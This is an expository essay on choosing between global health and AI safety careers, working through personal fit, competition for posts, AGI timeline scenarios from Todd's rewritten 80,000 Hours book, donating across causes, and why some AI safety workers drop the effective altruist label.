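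Suppose an average worker does 1 unit of good in global health and 10 in AI safety. A malaria specialist has a fit of 4 in global health, meaning she does four times as much good there as the average worker. She can't program and dislikes politics, so her fit in AI safety is only 0.2. She should stay in global health, where she does 4 units of good, because she would do only 2 in AI safety. Her fit is 20 times higher in global health, which outweighs AI safety's tenfold lead. If her fit in AI safety were 0.8, her fit would be only five times higher in global health, and she should move because she would do 8 units of good in AI safety.

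A twentyfold difference in fit is large but possible. 80,000 Hours cites a study of several fields in which the top tenth of workers made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15 per cent. The average member of the top tenth therefore contributed five times as much as the average worker and about 17 times as much as the average member of the bottom half. Someone who is 20 times better suited to global health would be near the top of that field and well down in the other. That could describe a specialist with twenty years of experience, but it is much less likely to describe a new graduate, who can't know her fit in either field. The best hiring tests correlate only about 0.4 with later performance, and some of the differences in output are due to luck.

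The example also treats AI safety as a single job. The specialist may have run large field trials, and an AI institute that can't find a good head of operations might value that experience more than programming skill. She should compare the best job she could get in each field. Todd said that people without a background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy within a couple of months, though he admitted many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants.

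Competition matters because a worker adds only what the next candidate would not have done. In a 2024 survey of people who lead effective altruist organisations, Rethink Priorities asked how much it was worth to fill a junior post, and how much to get the first-choice candidate instead of the second. The averages were about $272,000 and $89,000. On those figures, the first choice adds about a third of the post's value, plus whatever good the second choice does elsewhere. The survey covered only 25 people and their answers varied enormously, but it is still important to account for the second candidate. If an AI job has a strong second candidate and nobody else would run the malaria programme, the specialist has another reason to stay.

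### If AI matters thousands of times more

If AI safety work does thousands of times as much good as other work, as some people think, the specialist's fit hardly matters. With a factor of 1,000, she would do 200 units of good in AI safety even at a fit of 0.2, compared with 4 in global health. The same study found that the most productive person in a field usually produces about 100 times as much as the least productive. With a factor of thousands, even the least productive AI safety worker would therefore do more good than the best malaria researcher. On this view, almost everyone should take any useful job in AI safety, or earn money for it or campaign if nobody will hire them.

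Someone who favours breadth would ask where the factor comes from. The largest factors count future generations, and Rethink Priorities' models of the next few generations put work on existential risk at most about a hundred times ahead of bed nets. A factor calculated for the whole cause may also be too high for the next person to join it. Under 80,000 Hours' formula for neglectedness, the field's growth from 400 to 1,100 people would by itself reduce the good that one more worker does by almost two-thirds. A reader of the field count pointed out that research on making AI more capable seems to be growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, which may make each safety worker more valuable again.

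If growth and a strong second candidate each cut the lead by about two-thirds, roughly an eighth of it is left. A factor of 1,000 falls to about 120, so the specialist should still move, but a factor of 50 falls to about 6, so she should stay. These corrections therefore matter if the starting estimate is in the tens, but they don't refute an estimate in the thousands. Most of the disagreement about whether she should move is over which starting figure to believe.

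If AI work matters a thousand times more than global health work, a bad hiring decision in AI may also do a thousand times as much damage as one that wastes a global health grant. A person who expects to be careless or easily pressured therefore has a reason to stay out of some AI jobs, even on the view that only AI matters.

Donating avoids much of the problem of fit. Todd complained that many people who think AI is the most pressing cause still give to the Against Malaria Foundation. He accepted that money and labour can have different returns in the same field, but thought the difference would have to be extreme before someone should work on one cause and donate to another. His example was METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, which had told him it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. On his view, the malaria specialist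 could keep her job and donate to AI safety. Someone who divides her resources among worldviews could do the same, or work on AI safety and donate to malaria charities.

### Todd's three scenarios

Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* was published in May 2026, according to the Hoover Institution. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* notes that it is a full rewrite, ten years after the first edition. Most of the book is a general method for choosing a career, which readers can apply to any cause even if they reject Todd's own ranking of problems. That ranking puts two AI problems at the top: people losing control of AI systems, and a few people using AI to gain extreme power.

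In the interview he described three scenarios:

- AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows in about 2028 to 2030.
- The same thing happens more slowly, because computing power grows less quickly, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out or become too expensive, and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

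Some people would plan only for the first scenario because they think early work has more influence. Todd thinks most people shouldn't treat it as "three years or nothing". A first-year student might not have graduated by 2029, but someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might help 10 or 100 times as much.

An invented example shows why the same forecast can lead to different advice for different people. Suppose the student can take a junior job now, which does 3 units of good if AGI arrives by 2030 and 2 units if it comes later. Or she can train first, which does nothing if AGI arrives by 2030 and 10 units if it comes later. She should train unless she thinks AGI by 2030 is at least 73 per cent likely. An established official who starts now might do 30 units of good if AGI arrives by 2030 and 20 if it comes later. If he trains first, he might do 0 and 24. He should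 start now if AGI by 2030 is more than about 12 per cent likely. This matches Todd's advice that younger people should lean towards the middle scenario and established people can concentrate on the first. The real choice is less stark, since a junior job also provides training.

Todd suggested aiming for the year in which a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of extra help. More exactly, the product of the two peaks when her ability grows at the same percentage rate as the value of help falls. If that value falls by about 20 per cent a year, she should keep building skills while they improve by more than 20 per cent a year. Nobody can measure either rate well, but people can often tell when they have stopped learning quickly.

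### Comparing options after joining

Someone who already works on AI safety still has to choose between technical research, policy and advocacy, and can use the same tools that people use to compare causes. A researcher who ranks 600th among the applicants for 120 fellowships might do more good running an office. One who expects advanced AI to arrive before her research is useful might do more good building support for an AI pause. Todd wants governments to be able to impose such a pause for a year or two.

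The habit of comparing causes also helps people notice when a job does harm. Suppose an engineer at an AI company works on making a model follow instructions. Her work might lower the chance of extinction by 2 in a billion because the model behaves better, and raise it by 3 in a billion because the company sells more and builds the next model sooner. She can't observe either number, and her colleagues will praise the work whether or not it does more harm than good. To see the problem, she has to ask what would happen without her, which comes naturally to someone who has compared causes. She could also decide in advance what would make her leave, such as the company dropping a safety test it had promised to run.

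People can leave AI safety more easily if they have skills that other fields want and some savings. Those who chose AI because it ranked first among causes also know which cause ranked second.

The opposite case is that comparing causes distracts from the work. A cardiologist doesn't reconsider every year whether to work on cancer instead, and her patients would gain little if she did. An AI researcher who spends her evenings studying the moral weight of hens will probably know less about AI than a colleague who spends them reading AI papers. If advanced AI is three years away, she has little time to spare, and if she has already concluded that AI matters most, further comparison will rarely change what she does.

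That is a good argument against constant comparison, but a review of two days a year takes less than 1 per cent of her working time. If a review has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a job that does 50 per cent more good, it raises her expected impact by 2.5 per cent. Most of those two days should go on options within AI, where she is more likely to find a better job, but a few hours on other causes would be enough to notice a large change in the facts.

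### Dropping the label

Matt Reardon has the impression that many people in AI safety no longer call themselves effective altruists, but nobody seems to have counted them. The leaders whom Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2024 favoured a looser connection between AI safety and effective altruism. They agreed most strongly that AI safety work should include many more people who are "not into effective altruism". They also tended to agree that top universities should have separate groups for the two, and that most outreach about AI should not present effective altruist ideas.

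Some people in the field don't use the effective altruist label because they came to AI directly and never held the ideas. Others still hold the ideas but find that the name causes trouble in a ministry or a university department, especially since the collapse of FTX. A researcher who avoids the name but gives a tenth of her income to whichever charity she thinks does the most good still acts on the idea that matters for this dispute. Counting the people who use the label would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many in the field would change causes if the evidence changed.

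The leaders were less sure whether the field should adopt some of the movement's principles, such as scope sensitivity, and an unusually large number neither agreed nor disagreed. An AI safety researcher can apply scope sensitivity without having heard of effective altruism, for example by asking whether a project would affect one company's chatbot or every model that companies train.
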